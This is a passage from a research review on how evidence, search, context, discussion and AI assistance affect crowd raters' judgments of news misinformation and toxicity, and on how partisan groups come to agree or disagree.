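A company that buys ratings needs to know how evidence affects those ratings, whereas survey experiments measure what partisans believe. Resnick and colleagues, who devised the three-part model, gave liberals and conservatives evidence about news articles and published enough detail to separate its effect on rater noise from its effect on directional disagreement. In their data, evidence reduced both but didn't eliminate either. Other experiments show that searching can lead both political sides to make the same mistake, and that extra context can make raters more confident in their answers without making them agree more.

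### Three ways of rating the news

Resnick and colleagues recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them how misleading 368 news articles were. The scale ran from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). Each worker did one of three versions of the job, chosen at random:

- In the no-research version, workers skimmed the article for about a minute and then rated it.
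- In the search version, they also spent up to five minutes with a search engine, looking for evidence for and against the article, and pasted in the most convincing link they found.
- In the shared-links version, they did not search. They looked at up to four links that workers in the search version had submitted (the most popular among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives and overall) and chose the most convincing.

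In each version, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article. People who leaned both liberal and Democratic counted as liberals, those who leaned both conservative and Republican counted as conservatives, and everyone else counted as moderates.

Whether an article is misleading is mostly a question of fact, though an article can mislead without stating anything false. Resnick and colleagues had workers separately score how much harm misinformation about the topic would do, so that they would still rate a misleading article as misleading when its topic was trivial.

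The articles came from two collections. One contained articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged as worth checking, each with a factual claim in its headline or opening. The other contained the most popular article each day from five kinds of outlet: mainstream and low-quality outlets on the left and right, and low-quality outlets with no clear politics. The table gives the ICC for all raters and the correlation, across articles, between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings.

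| | No research | Search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.510 |
| Liberal–conservative correlation, all articles | 0.819 | 0.876 | 0.904 |
| Political articles, Facebook collection | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Non-political articles, Facebook collection | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Popular-news collection | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Both kinds of research brought the two sides closer. The largest gain was on the Facebook collection's political articles, where the sides had been furthest apart. Agreement on the popular-news collection hardly changed overall, although the correlation for its 98 articles from outside the mainstream rose from 0.69 to 0.73 with searching and 0.79 with shared links.

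### How much of the gain was noise

The correlation of 0.819 is below 1 partly because an average of 18 ratings still contains noise. Even two panels of liberals would not match perfectly. The ICC can be used to estimate how much of the mismatch is noise. The estimate below is approximate and is not part of Resnick and colleagues' analysis.

The reliability of an average is the correlation one would expect between it and a second average of the same number of ratings from the same pool of people. For n ratings, a standard formula gives

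reliability = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC).

With 18 ratings and an ICC of 0.422, the reliability of the average rating is 7.60/8.17 = 0.93. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.819 by this reliability gives 0.88, an estimate of the correlation with unlimited raters on each side.

| | No research | Search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of an 18-rater average | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
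| Observed liberal–conservative correlation | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Correlation corrected for noise | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The shared links reduced noise, since reliability rose, and also reduced directional disagreement, since the corrected correlation rose too. If they had reduced only noise, the observed correlation would have risen from 0.82 to about 0.84, but it reached 0.90. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from the two sides' underlying averages moving closer together. The corrected correlation was still 0.95 rather than 1, so the averages did not fully coincide.

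Resnick and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the remaining gap using a different method. In the search version, ratings from random panels of 18 workers correlated at 0.94, the value the formula predicts, while ratings from liberals and conservatives correlated at only 0.88.

The corrected figures are probably slightly too high because they use one ICC, calculated from all the raters together, for both liberals and conservatives. Differences between the political groups count as noise in that ICC, so it understates how consistent the ratings are within each group. It also fits subsets of the articles badly, and would give an impossible correlation of 1.03 for the non-political articles with shared links. But the main conclusion does not depend on the exact size of the correction, because the observed correlations also rose by far more than the fall in noise can explain.

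Correlation is also a limited measure of directional disagreement. If conservatives rated every article one point higher than liberals did, the correlation would be perfect. The correlation can also rise because the articles' average ratings spread out, even if the gaps between the groups stay the same size. This may have contributed to the rise from 0.88 to 0.95, as both kinds of research produced more ratings at the ends of the scale. However, for spread to explain the whole rise, the variance between articles would have had to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Given the ICCs, the variance among ratings of the same article would then have nearly doubled. That is hard to reconcile with the ratings, because many more articles had a consensus of 1 or 7 with research.

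### Why shared links lost to separate searches

Workers with shared links agreed with each other most, but large panels of workers who had searched for themselves agreed more closely with professional journalists. Four journalists who had just completed a selective mid-career fellowship researched and rated the same articles. Resnick and colleagues correlated a panel's average rating with the ratings of one journalist, and did the same for small panels of the other journalists. One journalist's ratings correlated with another's at 0.65, and the average of three journalists' ratings correlated with the fourth's at 0.73.

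| | No research | Search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker's correlation with a journalist | 0.463 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Workers needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

Single workers did about equally well whether they used shared links or searched. Resnick and colleagues also compared groups of five workers per article, randomly resampling the articles to test the result. Those who had searched did better than those with shared links in 98.4% of the resamples.

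The ICC helps to explain why. If one rater's correlation with a journalist is r, the correlation for the average of k raters is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)),

which approaches r/√ICC as the panel grows. For the workers who searched, the limit is 0.521/√0.458 = 0.77. For those with shared links it is 0.524/√0.510 = 0.73. The second group starts level but gains less from averaging, because its members' ratings are already more alike.

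Resnick and colleagues suggest that reading the same links led workers to make correlated errors. If so, some of the extra agreement in the shared-links version came from workers making the same mistakes. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the best procedure would combine a personal search with links found by other people, especially people with different politics. An AI system could also select the evidence, as in some later experiments.

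### Closer to each other or closer to the truth

The averages for all 368 articles hide two cases in which agreement between the political groups and agreement with journalists came apart.

On the political articles in the Facebook collection, research brought liberals' and conservatives' ratings closer together, raising their correlation from 0.69 to about 0.8, but hardly changed their agreement with the journalists. A single worker's correlation with a journalist was 0.42 without research, 0.43 with a search and 0.42 with shared links. It took about 15 workers to match two journalists with or without a search, and even 54 were not enough with shared links.

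The reverse happened in the popular-news collection. Searching left the liberal–conservative correlation at 0.83, but the number of workers needed to match three journalists fell from more than 54 to about 10. The figures for these subsets are less certain because the subsets are smaller than the full set, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that evidence can affect directional disagreement and shared error separately.

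The journalists may also have had offsets of their own. Without research, between three and four liberals predicted a journalist's ratings as well as another journalist did, while even 18 conservatives could not. After searching, it took about two liberals or five to six conservatives. Part of the conservatives' apparent improvement could be a move towards the journalists' own lean, if journalists lean left, but it would be a move towards the truth if liberals had been better informed about these articles. Resnick and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish these possibilities. For the Facebook collection, they repeated the analysis with three fact-checkers whom another research team had hired and got similar results. This makes it less likely that one eccentric journalist produced the pattern, but it doesn't rule out a lean common to the profession.

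The search job was also harder to qualify for. Only 28% of the people assigned to it passed the entry tests, compared with 41% for the no-research version and 39% for shared links. The workers who searched may therefore have already been more careful or skilled, which could explain some of their better match with journalists. This is much less of a concern for the shared-links result, because the pass rate was close to that of the no-research version. The shared-links version also had the highest correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings, so the fall in directional disagreement is better established than the advantage of searching.

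Facebook funded the study, and Resnick was a paid consultant to the company until shortly after the ratings were collected. The workers rated articles weeks or months after publication, so fact-checks and follow-up stories had time to appear. Resnick and colleagues warn that searching may become less useful if platforms start to rely on it, because people who spread false stories could plant pages that seem to corroborate them.

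### When searching makes false news more believable

Pages that corroborate false stories are already common enough to mislead people who search. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, with or without searching online. The most common verdict among professional fact-checkers determined whether each article counted as "true" or "false or misleading". The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching changed the share of people who called an article true.

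| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | Different people | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New articles | Same people, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. Articles from experiment 2, months later | Same people, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. New articles about COVID-19 | Same people, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
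| 5. New articles, with browsing recorded | Different people | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching made people more inclined to believe both true and false articles. In experiments 2 to 4, belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones, so people became worse at telling them apart. Those experiments compared people's ratings before and after a search, so reconsidering the article could explain part of the change. In experiments 1 and 5, which compared separate groups, belief in true articles rose slightly more.

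In experiment 2, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

Experiment 5, in which Aslett and colleagues recorded the search results that people saw, suggests a reason. They looked up each news site's score from NewsGuard, which rates sites for reliability. Searches about false articles led 38% of people to at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% for true articles. Some false stories use phrases that reputable outlets don't, so anyone who searches for those phrases finds mainly sites repeating the story. Researchers call this a data void. For example, one article in the experiment warned of an "engineered famine". An unreliable source appeared in 63% of searches that included "engineered" before "famine", but in none that used "famine"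 without "engineered".

People who searched by pasting in an article's headline or web address were especially likely to encounter a data void. Of these searches, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search this way. A reader who finds the same false story on five sites may think five sources have independently confirmed it.

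Belief in false articles rose among people who saw the least reliable search results and did not rise detectably among those who saw only highly reliable ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. People chose their own search terms, which affected the results they saw, so those who saw unreliable results may have differed in other ways from those who saw reliable ones.

In a related paper, *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) examined whether searching mainly helped people confirm their politics. Searching raised belief in false articles by 9 percentage points among people whose politics matched the article's slant and by 12 points among people whose politics didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's overall estimates, 5.9 points for false articles and 7.1 for true ones,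 are almost identical to those of experiment 1 above, and the design is the same. The two papers probably share data here, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

If searching makes both liberals and conservatives more likely to believe the same false article, comparing the two groups would not reveal this shared error.

More information helped when the researchers supplied it directly. People who read the whole article instead of only its headline and opening were 5.9 to 8.9 percentage points more likely to match the fact-checkers' verdict. Showing an article's source reduced belief in articles from low-quality outlets by 6 or 7 points. It also raised belief in articles from mainstream outlets by about 4 points, but only when people could read the full text. Unlike search results, which depend on what the reader types, an article's text and source are the same for every reader.

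Searching can also correct people. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people found misleading videos about the pandemic less credible after searching the internet. Their average credibility score fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They were already fairly sceptical, and a well-known pandemic myth may have attracted more corrections than a two-day-old news story. The pandemic alone can't explain the difference, because searching had the opposite effect in experiment 4, which also concerned COVID-19.

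### Reconciling the search experiments

Aslett's results seem to contradict those of Resnick and colleagues, whose workers matched journalists better after searching. The choice of articles probably doesn't explain the difference. Several members of Aslett's team had assembled the popular-news collection from the same five kinds of outlet they used in their own experiments, and searching improved the match with journalists on that collection too.

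Aslett and colleagues counted how often people believed false articles, while Resnick and colleagues measured whether workers and journalists ranked articles similarly. If a search made every article seem half a point less misleading, more people would believe the false ones, but the correlation between workers' and journalists' ratings would not change. Searching could therefore improve how people rank articles while making them too trusting overall.

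For example, suppose a panel rates three articles 2, 5 and 4 for how misleading they are, and the journalists rate them 2, 5 and 7. After searching, the panel rates them 1, 3 and 4.5. The correlation with the journalists rises from 0.74 to nearly 1, but the panel's average falls from 3.7 to 2.8, further from the journalists' 4.7. A platform that ranks articles for checking would prefer the ratings made after searching, because they put the articles in the same order as the journalists' ratings. A platform that puts a warning on everything above 3.5 would flag two articles before the search but only one afterwards.

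The instructions also differed. Resnick and colleagues told workers to look for evidence on both sides and admitted only people who passed tests of political knowledge and understanding of the instructions. Aslett and colleagues gave people less guidance, but an extra experiment with differently worded instructions produced similar effects. Timing seems less important, since their experiment 3 still found the effect months after the articles were published.

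There was also some doubt about which articles were false, because Aslett's fact-checkers agreed with each other only moderately (kappa = 0.42). When the analysis kept only false articles whose verdict would have stood even if one fact-checker had changed their mind, the effects were in the same direction, but two of the four effects tested were no longer statistically significant on the true-or-false question. Some of the "mistakes" that searching produced may therefore have been defensible judgements about borderline articles.

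### Context for ratings of similarity and offence

Many ratings concern matters that no search can settle, such as how offensive a comment is. Context can still help if raters don't understand what they are judging. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to separate that problem from real disagreement by having each rater give a range, from the lowest to the highest score they would accept for an item, instead of a single score. Wide ranges indicate ambiguity, because the raters are unsure. Disagreement is high when raters' ranges overlap less than ranges of those widths would by chance.

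Suppose two people rate a comment's toxicity on a scale from 0 to 10. One gives a range of 2 to 6 and the other 4 to 8. Half of each range overlaps with the other, slightly more than the 40% expected by chance. Then both read the comment it was replying to and narrow their ranges to 2 to 4 and 6 to 8, which don't overlap at all. Context has halved the ambiguity and increased the disagreement. Neither rater has made a mistake. The difference between them was just harder to see when their ranges were wide.

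Chen and Zhang tested two remedies, context and guidelines, on 50 word pairs rated for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages rated for toxicity. The context was example sentences for the words and the preceding comment for the toxicity task. The guidelines came out of discussions between workers. New raters then judged all the items with the context or with the guidelines.

| Remedy and measure | Word similarity | Toxicity |
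|---|---|---|
| Context: ambiguity of the most ambiguous tenth | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Guidelines: disagreement on the most disputed tenth | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Context: disagreement across all items | +2.06% | +3.54% |

Context helped when raters had been unsure, while guidelines helped on items they had disagreed about. Supplying context for every item slightly raised average disagreement in both tasks, as we would expect from the example above, but neither increase was statistically significant by the threshold Chen and Zhang had set in advance. Guidelines made raters less certain about the most disputed word pairs, however, perhaps by giving them more kinds of similarity to consider.

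The large reductions are based on very little data, since a tenth of 50 items is only five and about five people rated each item under each condition. Items chosen for extreme scores also tend to score less extremely when new people rate them, even if nothing else changes. The experiment partly controls for this, because the same items went through both remedies and only the one aimed at their problem produced a significant improvement. When Chen and Zhang simulated using each remedy only where it was needed, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

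The guidelines also reduced disagreement in a different way from evidence. Under one guideline, statements about policies, as opposed to people, are not toxic. This settles a question of value by rule without adding information about any comment, and raters who think an attack on a policy can be toxic have to set their opinion aside. The rule makes scores more consistent, which may be what a website's operator wants from moderators, but it doesn't show that the raters now agree. Chen and Zhang also didn't compare groups of raters, so the disagreement they measured could be personal, directional or both.

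### Telling raters about a writer's dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues gave raters context to correct a bias with a known direction. They first found that features of African American English were associated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive. They then drew raters' attention to a tweet's dialect or its writer's likely race. Raters told about the dialect were significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive.

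The extra information could have lowered the rate of offensive labels in two ways. Some raters may have misunderstood the tweets, for instance by reading a friendly phrase as an insult, and knowing the dialect would correct that mistake. Others may have understood the tweets but applied a gentler standard once they knew who was speaking, or worried about seeming prejudiced. Asking raters what they thought each tweet meant, before and after giving them the information, would help to separate these explanations.

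The difference matters for accuracy because a rater who now understands a harmless tweet should still recognise an abusive one in the same dialect, while a rater who has only become more lenient would also miss some abuse. That leniency resembles the effect of the searches that increased belief in both true and false news, because the information moves ratings in one direction whether or not the change is right for each item.

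A fall in the average doesn't show what happens to directional disagreement either. In earlier work on toxicity, conservative raters were more likely than liberals to call posts in African American English toxic. Information about dialect would narrow that gap only if it lowered conservatives' ratings more than liberals'. Testing this requires separate averages for each group under each condition, which Resnick and colleagues compared.

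### Discussion on tasks with a right answer

Discussion lets raters hear each other's arguments, which can help them notice something they missed. It works very well when a task has clear rules. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired workers who had given opposite answers and let them argue in a chat window. In one task, workers decided whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place, under official rules with some surprising consequences. For example, the rules allow a reader to infer that a national official lives in the country, but not that a city official lives in the city.

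Discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points in a group whose members each read a single prewritten counterargument. A discussion partner can ask about a worker's particular mistake and reply to it, which a prewritten counterargument may not address. Chen and colleagues also tried a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, for which writing counterarguments in advance would be impractical. Discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%, though only 12 people took part.

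When workers in the first task changed their answers, an argument had usually convinced them (79% of cases), though sometimes they had learned a rule (18%). Discussion improved the answers but took nearly four minutes of paid time on average, compared with 14 seconds for reading a counterargument. To correct simple mistakes, a company might do better to spend that time on more raters. But if most raters misunderstand a rule, adding more of them strengthens the wrong majority, whereas in a discussion one person who knows the rule can correct a partner.

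### Disagreements that discussion can't resolve

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, added a more subjective task. Their 316 participants either assessed sentences about where people had lived or died, or judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. They first answered alone, then joined groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of online chat, each person privately chose a final answer or declared the disagreement irresolvable.

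The workers expected disagreement for different reasons in the two tasks. Before the discussion, 49% of those judging the factual sentences blamed missing context, compared with 4% of those judging sarcasm. For sarcasm, 43% blamed contradictory clues in the text, compared with 18% for the factual sentences. After the discussion, 43% of the sarcasm group also said that people had different definitions in mind. Background information might help with missing context, but it can't determine which definition of sarcasm people should use.

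Groups were less likely to reach agreement when their members blamed the disagreement on subjectivity, unclear definitions or contradictory clues. In Schaekermann and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of resolving a case were almost 90% lower if everyone in the group called it subjective than if nobody did. Workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so the relationship may partly run the other way, with some workers deciding that a case was subjective because they had failed to persuade each other. The type of task had no significant effect on whether groups agreed.

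Arguments seem to have done more than social pressure to produce agreement. Groups that started with a two-to-one majority adopted the majority's answer only about half the time. Workers who discussed the factual sentences also became more accurate, while those in smaller comparison groups who only learned that others disagreed, or who reconsidered alone, showed no detectable improvement. Still, the workers knew they could earn a bonus if everyone in the group chose the expert answer, which gave them some reason to converge.

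Groups that attributed their disagreement to missing context were more likely to settle on the correct answer, while groups that thought the question needed more expertise were less likely to. Discussion can spread one member's knowledge to the others, but if nobody in the group knows the answer, the members may only end up agreeing on a wrong one.

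## Experiments that give raters an AI assistant

An AI assistant can search and summarise faster than a human discussion partner, and it can give every rater the same help. If that help includes a verdict, raters who accept it will agree with each other even if it is wrong.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how strong this effect can be by asking 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 excerpts about COVID-19 in New York, either unaided or with labels suggested by GPT-4. Of the labels GPT-4 suggested, 40% were applied by a majority of the unaided readers and 8% by all five. Among readers who saw the suggestions, these figures rose to 81–87% and 28–38%, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. The suggestions made people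 more confident but no faster.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 as a developer might, treating the majority's labels as correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.47 against the unaided readers and 0.79 against readers who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Choosing a theme is partly subjective, so nobody can say whether the suggestions improved the labels. But a developer who tests a model against labels it suggested is largely comparing the model with itself.

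### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Researchers can check whether assisted raters are right when the questions are factual. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

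The team built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict from the properly formatted runs. They used the share of those runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Unaided online workers were correct 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote (an appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers' majority vote was correct 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

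Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and used the workers' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. This produced about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

Routing also means that no rater sees 85% of the sentences, so disagreement can't reveal the AI's mistakes in them. The AI made about 125 mistakes in those 1,638 sentences.

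### Evidence without a verdict

The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences on which its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues divided workers into ten groups, one unaided and nine that saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives individual accuracy on these sentences for three of the groups. The figure marked "about" is calculated from the others in its row.

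| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they over-relied on it, making more mistakes than they would have made alone. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused significant over-reliance. Showing only the verdict did not, although raters were somewhat less accurate when it was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, and neither did two AI arguments for opposite verdicts.

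Only the combination of search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues point out that the quotations may have been accurate and useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how raters cope with misleading quotations, which could shift a whole panel's judgments just as a wrong verdict does.

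Raters over-relied on the AI even though the instructions told them repeatedly that it could be wrong. In a further test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were correct, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Payment had reduced partisan gaps in survey experiments, where many people seem to have known that they didn't know the answer, but a rater who sincerely believes a wrong verdict has no better answer to give.

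### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only version with more workers to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was correct on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole routing system to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the workers had no help.

Much of that two-point gain may have come from practice, since workers from all the earlier experiments could take part in the evidence-only version, while the unaided ratings came from the first experiment. Jain and colleagues later ran both versions at the same time with practised workers. Unaided individuals rated 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Routing reached 90.3% accuracy with unaided workers and 90.5% with workers who saw evidence, a difference too small to be meaningful.

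Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, reduced raters' individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The same round suggests that raters who saw the full output more often made the same mistakes as one another, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most raters have taken from the same assistant. The published totals for the routing system imply that voting on the 280 sentences raised accuracy from 74% to about 78% among unaided raters. Among raters who saw the full output, the majority was right about 69% of the time, no better than the average individual in that group.

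Practice with an assistant may also teach people less than practice without one. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 640 Americans to one of three groups. One group saw an AI verdict with its sources, another explored evidence with an AI guide that left the verdict to them, and a control group read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited another 321 people, who checked claims on their own. Ten days after the session, participants judged new claims without help.

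| Group | Accuracy after the session | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided evidence | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Both kinds of AI help worked very well while people had them, but people showed no detectable gain in skill afterward. The result for people who searched on their own is less certain, because the researchers recruited them separately and fewer than half returned for the second session.

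Here, withholding the AI's verdict made almost no difference to immediate accuracy. But the guided version could retrieve professional fact-checks of the claim, which contain their own verdicts, so it was a weaker test of evidence alone than the quotations in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

Raters might catch an assistant's mistakes if they have time to investigate. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions online, or roughly 16 hours per person. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

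Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and revised their estimates. Participants were told that the AI was right most of the time but not always. They then did their own research and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

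Accuracy was 0.73 with this guidance and 0.74 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who accepted every AI answer and did no research would have scored 0.75. Experts reviewed the guidance for the twelve questions the AI got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

On average, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

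Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Some increase in confidence is reasonable, because an unsuccessful search for contradictions is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that research turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. Finding nothing should then multiply the odds that the AI is right by 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, while finding a contradiction should divide them by 10. Across all the wrong answers, the average change in log odds is

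0.8 × ln 1.225 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.30.

So even though most searches find nothing, a person who weighs the results correctly should on average lose confidence in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log odds too, and found that it rose. This suggests that participants gave too much weight to finding nothing. However, the result is based on only twelve wrong answers, and the web may have been unusually misleading about some of them.

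This differs from the political bias in earlier experiments because participants had no stake in whether a Lojban translation was correct. But the AI's answer gave them all the same starting belief, so their errors may not have been independent even though they searched separately.

### Deferring without evaluating

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known success from 2022. Bowman and colleagues had reported that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than they or the model did alone. This seemed to show that people can get good answers from a model they can't fully trust.

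On exam questions that test factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people asked nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone evaluating the model's answers. For example, suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55%. The model gets 65% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person answers the 40% they know and copies the model on the rest, the pair scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 79%. But the person never catches a mistake on a question they couldn't already answer. If AI systems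 come to work mostly on questions people can't answer, the strategy amounts to accepting whatever the systems produce.

The length of the conversations is only indirect evidence of deference, because people may have asked more about questions they found harder and also got those wrong more often. The pattern was also absent from a second task about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Participants could seldom have known the answer beforehand in that task, so Recchia and colleagues would not expect the strategy to help.

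### A common verdict on a divided panel

Showing all raters the same verdict can reduce both rater noise and directional disagreement while adding a shared error. In the three-part model's panel of 25, twenty raters average 6 and five average 4 when the correct rating is 5. Suppose an AI assistant first shows everyone its own rating, and each rater settles halfway between that rating and the one they would have given alone.

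| AI's rating | Group averages | Gap between groups | Noise in the panel mean | Expected panel mean | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None shown | 6.0 and 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 5.6 | 0.45 |
| 5 (correct) | 5.5 and 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 5.3 | 0.11 |
| 7 (too high) | 6.5 and 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 6.3 | 1.71 |
| 3 (too low) | 4.5 and 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 4.3 | 0.51 |

The AI assistant halves the gap and the noise in every case, so the panel looks equally reliable whether the AI is right or wrong. But when the AI's rating is 7, the squared error nearly quadruples.

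The assistant helps overall only if it is right often enough. If its mistakes are always two points and are too high as often as too low, it must be right on more than about 66% of items to reduce the average squared error. If it always errs upwards, as this panel already does, it must be right on more than 79%. Both thresholds assume that raters trust the assistant equally whether it is right or wrong. Evidence that helps raters recognise its mistakes would lower the thresholds.

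The gap halves only because both groups give the AI the same weight. If the smaller group ignores the AI, the gap widens from 2 points to 2.5 when the AI gives a rating of 7, and narrows only to 1.5 when it gives the correct rating of 5.

### Assistance for liberals and conservatives

The experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues show how assistance affects accuracy. Neither team compared identity groups, so the experiments don't show whether assistance reduces directional disagreement.

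He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, compared liberals and conservatives. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a 5-point scale, questioned an AI fact-checker about each one, and rated it again. One version of the fact-checker used left-leaning news outlets and expressed left-leaning views, and the other used right-leaning outlets and expressed right-leaning views. Participants in the first experiment used both versions, and those in the second chose one.

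| Headline and AI verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, correctly labelled | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, wrongly labelled false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, correctly labelled | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, wrongly labelled true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced trust in the headline about as much as a correct verdict increased it. The AI's politics made little difference. People gained somewhat less trust in a true headline when both the headline and the fact-checker were far from their own politics, but false headlines showed no such pattern.

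Correct verdicts made both liberals and conservatives more accurate without closing the gap between them. The two groups initially differed on true headlines that had needed fact-checking, which conservatives trusted less than liberals did. He and colleagues measured this gap on a scale where 0 means neither group tends to give higher ratings and 1 means every liberal rating is higher than every conservative one. In the first experiment, the gap was 0.15 before a correct verdict and 0.16 afterwards. In the second, it was 0.28 before and 0.23 afterwards.

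In the second experiment, a gap of 0.17 also appeared on true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press, where the groups had not differed significantly before. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives may distrust fact-checking sites such as Snopes, which the AI had to cite where possible. No comparison group rated the headlines twice without the AI, so some of the change may come from raters reconsidering their answers.

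These fact-checkers were right about most headlines, but not every assistant is. He and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT labelled only 15% of true headlines as true (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*). ChatGPT's help did not reliably make people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

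Churina and colleagues come closest to comparing how evidence and verdicts affect each party. The AI verdict helped Democrats and Republicans about equally. The guided evidence seemed to help Democrats more, but the difference was just short of statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.052). If the difference is real, letting raters judge the evidence themselves may avoid some over-reliance on the AI but allow political groups to reach different conclusions. The analysis measured how much each party's accuracy improved, not whether its mistakes leaned in a political direction, so it can't settle whether evidence removes systematic disagreement.

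### When groups trust different assistants

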